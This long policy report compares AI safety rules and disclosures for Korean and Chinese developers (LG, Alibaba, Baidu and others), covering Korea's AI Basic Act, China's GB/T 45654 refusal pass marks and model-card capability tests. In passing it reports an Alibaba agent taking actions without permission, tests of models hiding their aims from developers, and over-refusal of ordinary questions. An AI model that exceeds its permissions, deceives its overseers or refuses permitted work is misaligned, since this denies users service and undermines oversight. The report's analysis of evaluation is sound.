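The institute credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment. It recommended that the company publish a full framework and a whistleblower policy. It also criticised Alibaba and two other Chinese developers for leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance, which it called "complete passivity". Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, although its Chinese competitor Z.ai did, so Alibaba may have some safety practices that it has not disclosed.

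The institute's evidence predates Qwen4-Max. Unlike Samsung's framework, the data filtering and safety training Alibaba described for that model directly address severe misuse. To set a threshold, Alibaba would also have to state how much remaining attack skill in the model would lead the company to cancel the release.

### The pledge that Alibaba and Baidu signed

In December 2024, Alibaba and Baidu were among 17 companies that signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek also signed, as did Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese companies that have accepted the Seoul commitments. Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, signed separately, so one company's signature may not cover every company linked to its group.

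The signatories committed to appointing a leader and a team for AI safety, testing their models, protecting data, securing their infrastructure, being open about what their models can and cannot do, and carrying out safety research. The research is meant to include "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the pledge closely mirrors the Seoul commitments. That is fair for red teaming and transparency, but the texts differ on what happens when a model is too dangerous.

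| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before deployment, and during training "as appropriate" | Before a release or update |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines, with no stated duty to publish them |
| If a model exceeds the limit | Reduce the risk or, in the extreme, stop | No stated consequence |
| Open-source models | No separate commitment | "Appropriate safety measures" |
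| Security | Mainly for unreleased weights | Data, software and hardware, with regular penetration tests |
| Safety framework | Publish by February 2025 | No such duty, but disclose safety measures |

The Chinese pledge is stronger in some places. Signatories promise to test updates as well as new models, which matters because a small update can undo earlier safety training. They also have to consider open-source projects, which is relevant because these companies release many models openly.

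The baselines are the closest equivalent to Seoul's thresholds. If Baidu set one at the ability to break into a small company's network without human help, and a new ERNIE model could do this, the pledge would require Baidu to have a process for reducing the risk, but would not require it to withhold the model. Baidu could also keep the baseline private, so outsiders would not know that the model had crossed it.

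The testing priorities also differ. For large models, the signatories put general understanding, reasoning and decision-making first, along with performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. These tests could prevent much harm, for example by revealing that a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug. But the six commitments do not mention weapons of mass destruction, and a company could run all the priority tests without learning whether its model can help someone build such a weapon.

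Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, suggests an economic reason for the missing red lines. China's government wants AI to support growth and may not want to appear to overregulate after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

Singer also gives a reason to take the pledge seriously. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced it, and the ministry guides the alliance behind it. Recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 later formed a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The pledge may therefore also become law, which is less likely for promises companies make at international summits. For now, though, its wording gives regulators and journalists little to check.

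In July 2025, DeepSeek and other signatories described how they had carried out the commitments. These accounts are of some use, but readers cannot use them to compare companies without shared baselines. Secrss, a Chinese security news site, has reproduced a later version of the commitments, written in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association's members. That version still presents the commitments as self-regulation.

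Alibaba and Baidu made a narrower promise in July 2026, when they joined 29 other companies in a pact on how AI agents collect, process and use personal data. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) lists them among the first signatories. Privacy matters for both companies because an agent that shops or searches for someone may need their address, payment details and browsing history. But the pact covers only privacy, so it can't replace a limit on severe risks.

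Baidu's open models show how much the 2024 pledge leaves to each company. In November 2026, Baidu released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base after pre-training alone, without the usual safety training. Baidu had pledged "appropriate safety measures" for open-source work, but the pledge does not define "appropriate". Either a warning to developers or a full test of what a skilled attacker could do with the model might qualify, though they offer very different levels of protection. Baidu may have stricter internal rules, but its signature on the pledge is not evidence of whether it does.

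### What a threshold would add

Lists and project reviews catch many harms that a framework for severe risks would miss. KakaoTalk's assistant is far more likely to get a message from a student in despair over an exam than from someone planning a nerve-gas attack. LG has a category for exam stress, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers much larger disasters and leaves such conversations to other policies. Reviews can also find problems while they are cheap to fix. Replacing a dataset before training costs much less than retraining a finished model.

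A list of bad answers mostly measures what a model is willing to say, which can differ greatly from what it knows. On a test like LG's, a refusal would normally count as safe behaviour, whereas OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers in one of its scores for GPT-6 Astra's laboratory knowledge. Both approaches are reasonable because they measure different things. For a model with open weights, such as K-EXAONE 2.0, knowledge matters more, since anyone who downloads the model can try to train it to stop refusing.

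The lack of a threshold matters most just before a launch. If a new EXAONE model scored 97 on LG's safety test, its best result so far, but gave useful answers to six of the ten questions about weapons of mass destruction, LG's safety staff would probably object. Managers who wanted to launch could correctly reply that the model was safer than the last one by overall score. If LG had already decided that three such answers would block a release, the model would be held back regardless of its overall score.

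Thresholds are hard to set, as OpenAI found with its provisional scores for biology, and a company with weaker models may spend months on a limit that its models never approach. These are good reasons to start with a simple rule. Kakao's rule is one sentence long, and a few examples of high-risk results would make it much easier to check.

LG has less reason to wait, because it wants to finish a frontier-level EXAONE by January 2027 and is building an attack model for the government's cybersecurity project. K-AUT lists malicious software and breaking into systems as risks, so a successful attack model would fail those categories by design. LG needs to decide who may use the attack model, how to protect its weights, and what level of ability would make it too dangerous to share even with approved security companies.

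## What Korean and Chinese law requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services since August 2023. Korea's rules for advanced models apply above a certain amount of training, while China's rules mainly concern what a service tells its users.

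### The Korean duties

On the day the Act took effect, Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that it regulates only high-performance AI, high-impact AI and the transparency of generative AI. Korean officials called the safety duties for high-performance AI a world first, although the European Union's duties for the largest models had applied since August 2025.

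Those safety duties are in Article 32. A company must identify, assess and reduce risks while it develops and runs a system, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science minister. ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026) lists three conditions from the decree, and the duties apply only to a system that meets all of them:

1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
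2. It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
3. It could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights.

The first condition refers to the total number of operations used in training, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly gives it as operations per second, a speed that no existing computer comes near. The other two conditions are matters of judgement, so a company could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and still argue that Article 32 does not apply. A model trained with fewer operations is exempt, however dangerous it is.

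Whether an AI system counts as high-impact depends on its use, not its size. The category includes AI that screens job or loan applicants, and CSET's translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, also lists the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school. A small Kanana model that graded school essays could be high-impact, while a much larger chatbot for planning holidays might not be. Naver uses this category in its 2026 framework to decide which services need the most care.

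Companies that run high-impact AI need a plan to protect users, a way for people to supervise the system and step in, and records of what they did to make it safe. They must also "make efforts" to assess the AI's effect on basic rights before building it into a product, according to Cooley. That wording is weaker than a duty to carry out the assessment. If a system is both high-performance and high-impact, both sets of rules apply.

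The transparency rules require companies to tell users that a product relies on generative AI and to label its output. If people could mistake the output for something real, the label must be clear enough for the likely audience, considering their age and physical condition. For example, someone with poor eyesight should be able to tell that a video of a politician is fake. These rules help against deception, but they don't prevent a correctly labelled answer from containing instructions for a weapon.

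### Small fines and a grace period

AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* gives the maximum fine as 30 million won per violation, or roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a group the size of Samsung. Its list of offences includes refusing an inspection and ignoring an order to correct a problem, but not failing to assess risks under Article 32. A company that skipped the assessment would probably be fined only if it then ignored an order to carry it out.

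The government has also suspended the fines for now. According to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025), the science ministry promised this break in December 2025 but rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. AlgeriaTech says the break ends on 22 January 2027. Until then, the ministry can still inspect companies, demand data and order corrections. It can also suspend a service that it considers a safety threat, which would hurt Naver or Kakao far more than any fine in the Act.

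### Whether K-EXAONE reaches the threshold

LG has published enough about K-EXAONE, which it released in January 2026, for anyone to estimate its training compute. The usual formula multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

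K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for any one token. It is a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through eight of 128 specialised blocks and one shared block. Only the active parameters do any work, so they are the ones to count. LG trained the model on 11 trillion tokens:

6 × 23 billion × 11 trillion ≈ 1.52 × 10²⁴ operations

LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) gives the same figure for pre-training, which is about 1.5 percent of the Korean compute threshold.

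Even if the estimate counted all 236 billion parameters, the total would be only 16 percent of the threshold. The estimate leaves out later training, in which LG taught the model to reason and follow instructions, but that training would have had to use about 65 times as much compute as pre-training for the total to reach the threshold.

Solving the same formula for data gives the amount that other Korean models would need to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, the model card for K-EXAONE's successor, lists 37 billion active parameters but no token count. The table counts every parameter in Kakao's and Naver's larger models. If those models use only some of their parameters at a time, the threshold is harder to reach than the table suggests.

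| Model | Parameters counted | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | 23 billion active | 725 trillion |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 37 billion active | 450 trillion |
| Kakao's large Kanana model | 155 billion in total | 108 trillion |
| Naver's next HyperCLOVA X | 500 billion in total | 33 trillion |

By comparison, Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models in 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens. LG and Kakao are therefore very unlikely to have crossed the threshold with these models. Naver could cross it with a realistic amount of data, but only if its model used all or nearly all of its parameters for every token, which few models of that size do.

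The attack model that LG is building for the government's cybersecurity project is more worrying. The project has 4,000 graphics processors, which LG has to share with Naver, for its defence model. If each processor performs a quadrillion useful operations per second, a reasonable figure for a current chip, all 4,000 would have to work on a single model for about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. LG could therefore finish the attack model without having to report to the minister under Article 32.

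### What Korean law leaves out

Training compute is a reasonable first filter because regulators can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. But it is a poor measure of the risk from a model trained for one dangerous skill. A Korean law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations probably applies to some of the largest American models sooner than to anything the Korean groups have built.

Some Korean lawmakers want to close this gap. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. One, from Kim Sung-won and other lawmakers, would let the government designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. If officials could designate models based on their capabilities, they could include LG's attack model regardless of its training compute. Another bill would require companies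 to set limits on an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

The changes passed so far concern other subjects. Amendments in force since 21 July ask public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, and support people who have difficulty using AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). An October amendment requires government-funded projects to share their training data, according to Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026). On 6 November the presidential AI strategy committee decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones, according to 김's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026). Any new rule on dangerous models would therefore probably become part of the Basic Act.

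The Act does not apply to defence or national security, for which the committee plans a separate law. Naver's light model for drones and tactical vehicles may therefore fall outside the Act when the armed forces use it, although the Act covers the company's search assistant.

The Act is also unclear about internal use. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed out that the Act's duties fall on companies that "provide" AI. A bank that screens loan applicants with its own model could argue that it provides loans and only uses AI internally. It might then not tell applicants that AI had judged them, which would make it hard for them to challenge the decision. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported that Kang was asking the government to rule out this reading, not claiming that it was correct.

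A future version of Samsung's Gauss could be large enough for Article 32 while only employees were using it. If only models that a company provides to others count, Samsung could put off assessing severe risks until launch, which would be too late to prevent damage during internal tests, such as the Hugging Face hack.

Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, told the same seminar that the Act does not adequately divide responsibility between a model's developer and the company that runs the service, or set out how an injured person can get compensation. This division is especially important for the conglomerates, which often combine their own models with other companies'. Jeong nevertheless warned against new rules until the government had assessed what they would cost and how much risk they would remove.

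Article 32 requires the developer of a system that meets all three conditions to assess and reduce risks, but it doesn't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. The developer has to decide that, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their frameworks.

### How a Chinese service reaches the public

China's Interim Measures cover generative AI that companies offer to the public in mainland China, but not research or internal tools. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any general chatbot could, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

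Filing works much like applying for a licence. The company assesses its own service and gives its report to the regulator's local branch, along with material such as its test questions and lists of blocked keywords. Officials review the documents and test the service before the national office decides whether to accept the filing. After getting approval, Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Measures took effect.

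A provider that breaks the rules can face a warning, an order to correct the problem or the suspension of its service. Laws such as the Cybersecurity Law allow heavier penalties. Chinese companies therefore have a stronger reason to follow these rules than Naver and Samsung have to keep their Seoul promises.

The Measures do not specify what counts as safe enough. The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Regulators can use it when handling filings. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but a company that ignored it would have to persuade the regulator in some other way that its model is safe.

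Baidu and Alibaba Cloud are listed among the organisations that drafted the standard. Their engineers know which tests are practical, but the two companies also helped write the tests that their own models have to pass.

### The tests and their pass marks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the state, separatism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

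Before the tests, the company has to write three banks of questions and update them at least once a month. Testers then take random samples.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent free of all 31 risks in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
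| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5 percent refused |

The limit on refusals keeps a company from making a chatbot look safe by having it refuse every question about Chinese politics. The bank of questions that the chatbot should answer therefore has to include China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes, as well as subjects such as gender and health.

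Suppose a company tests a new shopping assistant. People judge 930 of 1,000 answers to be free of the listed risks, and software accepts 915. Both results pass because they are above 90 percent. The assistant wrongly refuses 12 of 300 ordinary questions, or 4 percent, which is also acceptable. But it fails the test because it refuses only 282 (94 percent) of the 300 questions it should refuse, and it needs to refuse at least 285.

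The developers then train the model to be more cautious. It now refuses 291 of the 300 dangerous questions, or 97 percent, but it also refuses 18 of the ordinary ones. The limit is 15, so it fails again. For the model to pass, the developers have to train it to distinguish dangerous questions from ordinary ones.

Besides good scores on all three tests, the company needs written rules on matters such as accuracy and refusals, technical measures to make answers more reliable, and proper labels on generated images and videos. If any item is missing, the whole part on model output is non-compliant.

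The standard defines model-generated content as what the model itself produces, before any other processing. A company therefore should not reach 90 percent by having a guard model remove bad answers. This definition is useful for open-weight models such as Qwen, because people who download one usually run it without Alibaba's filters.

Other rules apply before and after these tests. A company may not collect data from a source if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy", the standard's word for content that the authorities consider harmful. People must check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. The company must also look for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and reassess the model after important updates.

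The standard also covers AI that runs on a phone. The device must screen what the model generates, keep safety logs and receive security updates when it is online. Samsung's framework is about on-device AI but is less specific about what a phone should do after it is sold.

### What the Chinese tests leave out

The 31 risks do not explicitly include help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human control. A recipe for nerve gas could count as endangering someone's health, or as content that other laws prohibit, but a company can fill its question banks without including any questions about nerve gas. The bank of questions the model should refuse only has to cover the first two groups of risks (political and social content, and discrimination), and endangering health is in neither group.

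The pass mark also treats all failures alike, so the overall score can hide the most serious ones, as with LG's safety test. Up to 100 of 1,000 answers may contain a listed risk, and 20 useful answers about making weapons would count the same as 20 insults about someone's job.

Like LG's, the three tests also measure only a model's responses, not its knowledge or its actions as an agent with tools.

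Another gap is that the standard does not clearly cover the release of model weights alone, because it defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface, either to users or to other programs. Baidu must pass the tests before it offers an ERNIE chatbot to the Chinese public. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, which had no safety training, might well fail the 90 percent test, but Baidu could still publish it for others to run.

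In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee and other bodies published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers both the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons and the possibility that AI could escape human control. A draft standard from Shanghai addresses similar risks. The framework is only guidance, however, and as of mid-2026 no binding national rule required companies to test models for these dangers or to withhold models that had them.

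The framework may still matter, because Chinese regulators often try out ideas in guidance first. GB/T 45654 grew out of a technical document that the same committee published in February 2024, and became a national standard less than two years later. A future edition could add weapons to the list of risks without changing the filing system.

### Whether filing can replace a published framework

Alibaba and Baidu have no published safety framework, but they must satisfy a regulator. Defenders of the Chinese system argue that this oversight is worth more than a voluntary document because the rules carry penalties, the numerical requirements are the same for every company, and officials can see evidence that a company would never publish. Alibaba cannot lower the 95 percent refusal rate in response to a competitor's better model, whereas the US labs could weaken their pledges to pause because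 they had written those pledges themselves.

This argument is right about enforcement. The Korean documents also have a weakness, since neither Naver's framework nor Samsung's has any pass mark as clear as those in GB/T 45654. If a Chinese chatbot has completed its filing, there is some reason to think it refuses most requests for illegal content.

Critics reply that outsiders cannot see what happened. The regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the process, but not their scores, their worst failures or any changes that officials demanded. Regulators also may not apply the standard fully. CSET doubts whether they can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

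The Future of Life Institute also doubts that compliance shows much about Alibaba Cloud itself, writing that the company's "rating largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". The institute's reviewers graded the company much better on current harms than on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities. One would expect this gap if a company mostly did the work its regulator checks.

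Companies have a good reason to keep their test questions secret, because anyone could train a model to answer published questions well without making it safer in general. But that doesn't justify hiding the results, since Alibaba could publish Qwen4-Max's three scores, and the number of failures for each of the 31 risks, without revealing any questions.

The critics' objection about content is harder to answer than the one about secrecy. Even if Alibaba published every score, readers would not learn whether Qwen4-Max can help a novice make a pathogen, because the standard does not require that test. Filing can reasonably replace a voluntary promise about illegal content and discrimination, but it could replace a framework for severe risks only if the regulator added tests for weapons and cyberattacks, with a limit that applied regardless of a model's average score.

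Korean companies could one day make a similar argument, since Article 32 requires them to send the results to the minister but not to publish them. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks. LG cannot yet cite Article 32 as a substitute for its own framework, because K-EXAONE is far below the 10²⁶ threshold and the law therefore does not require LG to send the minister any results.

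## What the model cards report about dangerous capabilities

California's SB 53 requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how far outside evaluators took part. Korea and China have no such requirement, so the six Asian groups largely decide for themselves what to include in a model card.

### How to read a model card for safety

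A useful model card identifies the version tested, because developers often keep training a model until shortly before its release. The Future of Life Institute reported in its July 2026 index that Anthropic and OpenAI released the same versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that they had used in their final safety tests. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final tests but described the changes.

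Test results also depend on the model's settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a mode called Deep Think, which gives it more time to reason. In Google's cyberattack tests, the model did significantly worse with Deep Think switched on. A company that tested only this mode, expecting it to be the more dangerous one, could have underestimated the model.

The card should also show how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 on its chance of solving a hacking challenge at least once in 12 attempts. A model with a 20 percent chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has a 93 percent chance of solving it at least once in 12. The higher figure is more realistic for an attacker who can keep trying. Testers may also give the model tools such as a command line, or use a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse.

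A model's test score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 questions about faults in 52 laboratory protocols and compared it with 12 scientists who had PhDs. The scientist at the 80th percentile scored 36.4 percent, so a model that scored 40 percent would have beaten most of these experts, even though 40 percent looks low on its own.

In tests of how much a model helps people, the baseline is what they could do without it. Suppose novices complete 20 percent of a task with a search engine, 30 percent with AI models already on the market and 35 percent with a new model. The new model adds 15 percentage points over the search engine but only 5 over existing AI. Meta's baseline is "textbooks, internet, existing AI", according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), so Meta would count the 5-point gain.

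Developers differ in whether they connect capability results to decisions about risk. Meta rated its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, as high-risk for chemical and biological weapons. It then added safeguards, lowered the rating to "moderate or lower", and released the model. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software. Z.ai presented the score as a measure of performance and did not connect it to any decision about risk, although Anthropic used the same test in its safety assessment of Opus 4.7.

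### Tests by risk domain

The Future of Life Institute checked the documents for each company's flagship model, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Of the six Asian groups, it covered only Alibaba. In the table, deception includes a model hiding its abilities or aims from its developers. Manipulation means changing people's beliefs in harmful ways.

| Risk domain | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3.5 Max |
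|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Tested; needs strong safeguards, but below the level for novel weapons | Tested; High, below Critical | Tested; below Google's first critical level | No test found |
| Cyber | Tested; similar to Opus 4.6, no formal rating | Tested; High, below Critical | Tested; reached an early-warning level, below the first critical level | No test found |
| AI research | Tested; below the threshold | Tested; below High | Tested; below the early-warning level | No test found |
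| Deception | Tested; overall risk "very low" | Tested; no evidence of severe misalignment | Tested; below the early-warning level | No test found |
| Manipulation | Tested; no formal rating | No test found | Tested; below the early-warning level | No test found |

All four companies have since released newer models. OpenAI, at least, again connected test results to ratings in its September card for GPT-6 Astra.

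Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 shows what an entry marked "tested" can involve. In biology and chemistry, 11 experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, and Anthropic also tested it on long virology tasks and on designing DNA that would evade DNA sellers' screening. The experts found the model good at combining published research but weak at new approaches, and overconfident about whether its proposed steps would work. Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether the model could help make known weapons, so it required safeguards suited to a model that could.

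Opus 4.7 solved 96 percent of the challenges in one set of cyber tests on its first attempt, which leaves almost no room to measure a better model. Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had nearly exhausted this kind of test and began looking for harder ones. Anthropic also asked Opus 4.7 to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, and the UK AI Security Institute had it attack a simulated company network.

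For AI research, Anthropic relied partly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety framework. The officer drew on conversations with employees and concluded that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. The conclusion may well be right, but outsiders cannot repeat the assessment.

OpenAI's and Google's cards contain tests of similar depth. To see whether GPT-5.5 could speed up AI research, OpenAI gave it 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments. Google studied manipulation with human participants, whose odds of changing their beliefs were up to 3.6 times as high with Gemini 3.1 Pro as in a comparison without AI. Google, which had found the same maximum for the previous version, still placed the model below its early-warning level.

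The US cards also have gaps. None of the three companies reported a controlled trial to test whether its flagship model helped people carry out a dangerous task, although Anthropic had run such trials on Opus 4.6. The institute's reviewers also found almost no independent checks of the companies' evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had already used the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

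The institute also found no tests in these five domains for France's Mistral Large 3, so the lack of tests at Alibaba is not unique to China. But Alibaba's model is stronger than those of many companies that publish nothing, which gives its customers and developers more reason to want the results.

### What Alibaba has disclosed since

The finding covers only what Alibaba had published about Qwen 3.5 Max. It does not cover Qwen3.8-Max or Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba released after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

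Alibaba described removing training data that would improve Qwen4-Max's attack skills. Anthropic similarly experimented with ways to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training, but then tested the model and found it roughly as capable as its predecessor. A developer can sincerely try to remove a skill and still release a model that has it, which is a good reason to ask for test scores as well as a description of the method.

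Qwen4-Max's coding results make it more important to measure the filter's effect. Alibaba reported a score slightly above Claude Opus 5.5's on one coding test, and writing software requires some of the same skills as breaking into it. If the filter worked, Alibaba could show this by publishing hacking-test results for Qwen4-Max and for a version trained without the filter. If a second version of the flagship cost too much, Alibaba could compare a smaller pair of models instead.

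Alibaba deserves credit for publishing an account of an AI agent that took actions without permission during development. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the company had "properly addressed" the incident. Such openness is valuable because a company that hides its incidents can look safer than one that reports them. Repeated tests are still needed to show how often a model behaves this way, since an incident shows only that the problem occurred once.

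### K-EXAONE's 96.1 percent

LG publishes more safety figures than Alibaba, but they don't measure dangerous capabilities. K-EXAONE passed on 96.1 percent of its 2,260 answers in KGC-SAFETY, so about 88 failed. LG also published scores for the four domains of its risk taxonomy, K-AUT, which roughly show where the failures were.

| Domain | Items | Score | Approximate failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Human Values | 550 | 97.5 | 14 |
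| Social Safety | 750 | 96.9 | 23 |
| Korean Sensitivity | 600 | 94.3 | 34 |
| Future Risk | 360 | 95.0 | 18 |

The failure counts add up to 89 because of rounding. The largest group of failures concerned Korean history, politics and culture, where a bad answer is more likely to offend or mislead people than to help someone build a weapon. The 23 failures in Social Safety are more concerning because that domain includes chemical and nuclear weapons as well as fraud and disinformation. LG's scores don't show which of these subjects the model failed on.

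The 96.1 also applies only when K-EXAONE reasons before it answers. With reasoning switched off, it scored 88.4, which means about 262 failures, three times as many. The lower score is the relevant one for businesses that switch reasoning off to make the model faster and cheaper to run.

LG wrote the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, graded K-EXAONE's answers. For each answer, the grader received the question, the answer and LG's criteria, and returned a one or a zero. This is a cheap and consistent way to grade thousands of answers in six languages, but a small model may lack the chemistry knowledge to tell a working recipe from a useless one. If it misjudged 2 percent of the answers, it made about 45 errors, half the number of failures it recorded.

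LG AI Research calls the test "independent validation", which overstates its independence. LG organised its red teaming around the same 226 risks, then used the weaknesses it found to train EXAONE models. The test therefore checks whether LG fixed the kinds of fault it had been looking for. That is useful to LG's developers, but it is much less informative about risks that LG did not think of.

LG reports that K-EXAONE scored 89.9 on WildJailbreak, a test by outside researchers that uses disguised harmful requests, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B scored 98.2. On LG's own test, KGC-SAFETY, K-EXAONE led the same model by 96.1 to 92.5. LG deserves credit for publishing both comparisons. The results may differ because GPT-OSS is weaker on Korean subjects, as LG suggests, because K-EXAONE was better prepared for LG's test, or both.

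### The newer model and a harder test

K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 99.8 on KGC-SAFETY, according to LG AI Research's model card from July 2026. That leaves four or five failures, all of which could be mistakes by the judge, so the test can hardly measure further progress.

The card also gives a score for ROK-FORTRESS, a test that the US company Scale AI built with South Korea's AI Safety Institute (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, *ROK-FORTRESS*, 2026). This test is a better guide to severe risks than KGC-SAFETY. Nearly a third of its tasks (389 of 1,235) concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats, while the comparable share in KGC-SAFETY is less than 2 percent.

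The scoring also takes severity into account. Each task has up to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer contains a particular kind of harmful information. Generic information has a weight of one, information that helps someone get past a real obstacle has a weight of two, and direct help with a catastrophic act has a weight of three. A safe refusal gets a risk score of zero. If a task has one question of each weight, an answer with only generic information scores 1 out of 6, or 17 percent, and an answer with only the most dangerous information scores 3 out of 6, or 50 percent.

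In the original version, a high score means a dangerous model. LG presents high scores as good, so it probably reversed the scale. K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 89.5 on LG's version, up from 60.9 for the first K-EXAONE. The first model, which LG had promoted in January with a safety score of 96.1, did far worse when the questions came from outside LG and focused on national security.

When LG announced the new model, LG AI Research averaged its two results into a single safety score of 94.6. The average obscures the fact that the model scores near the maximum on one test but still gives some harmful answers on the other. Lee and colleagues also paired each harmful request in the benchmark with a harmless one on a similar subject, so testers can see whether a model avoids danger by refusing ordinary questions too. Neither the average nor LG's card includes that result.

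### Why refusals say little about capability

ROK-FORTRESS is a harder test, but like KGC-SAFETY it measures how a model responds rather than what it is capable of. A model with no information about growing pathogens would get a perfect score on questions about them, and so would a model with a great deal of information that always refuses to discuss it. If someone then removed the refusals, the second model could teach an attacker how to grow pathogens, while the first would still be useless for that purpose.

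A model's safety score can rise while its potential for harm also grows. Between the two versions of K-EXAONE, the score on LG's safety test rose from 96.1 to 99.8. The model also improved from 79.1 to 82.2 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 49.4 to 68.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether it can fix real software. Neither of these two tests measures skill with weapons or cyberattacks. But a model that has become much better at repairing code may also have become better at attacking it, and LG AI Research's card contains no hacking test that would show whether this happened.

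The card has no test of dangerous help with biology, AI research, deception or manipulation either. Its limitations section warns only about inappropriate, biased, incorrect and outdated answers. LG has since launched K-EXAONE 2.5, which did much better on the company's own ability tests, so any safety result for version 2.0 applies to an older and weaker model.

### What to look for from the other four groups

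The institute did not assess Baidu, Samsung, Naver or Kakao, so its index provides no evidence about their models. The table summarizes what is known about the six groups. "Not established" means that the company may have run such tests, but neither the index nor the company's published safety rules show whether it did.

| Company | Model | Evidence on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| LG | K-EXAONE 2.0 | No tests on the model card; two scores based on the safety of answers |
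| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | No tests found in any of the five domains |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Data filtering and safety training described; tests not established |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | Released after pre-training alone; tests not established |
| Samsung | Gauss | Framework requires general safety tests; dangerous-capability tests not established |
| Naver | HyperCLOVA X | Framework requires service reviews; dangerous-capability tests not established |
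| Kakao | Kanana | Risk rating required before release; dangerous-capability tests not established |

The companies' rules are only a partial guide to what each model card should contain. A card for Gauss could follow Samsung's framework completely and still omit tests of biological and hacking capabilities, so compliance is not evidence that Samsung ran those tests.

The most useful addition to a Kanana card would be the risk rating that Kakao's release rule requires and the results behind it. If Kakao rated a model "moderate" for misuse, readers could see from the results whether its staff had tested for weapons and cyberattacks or only for insults and scams.

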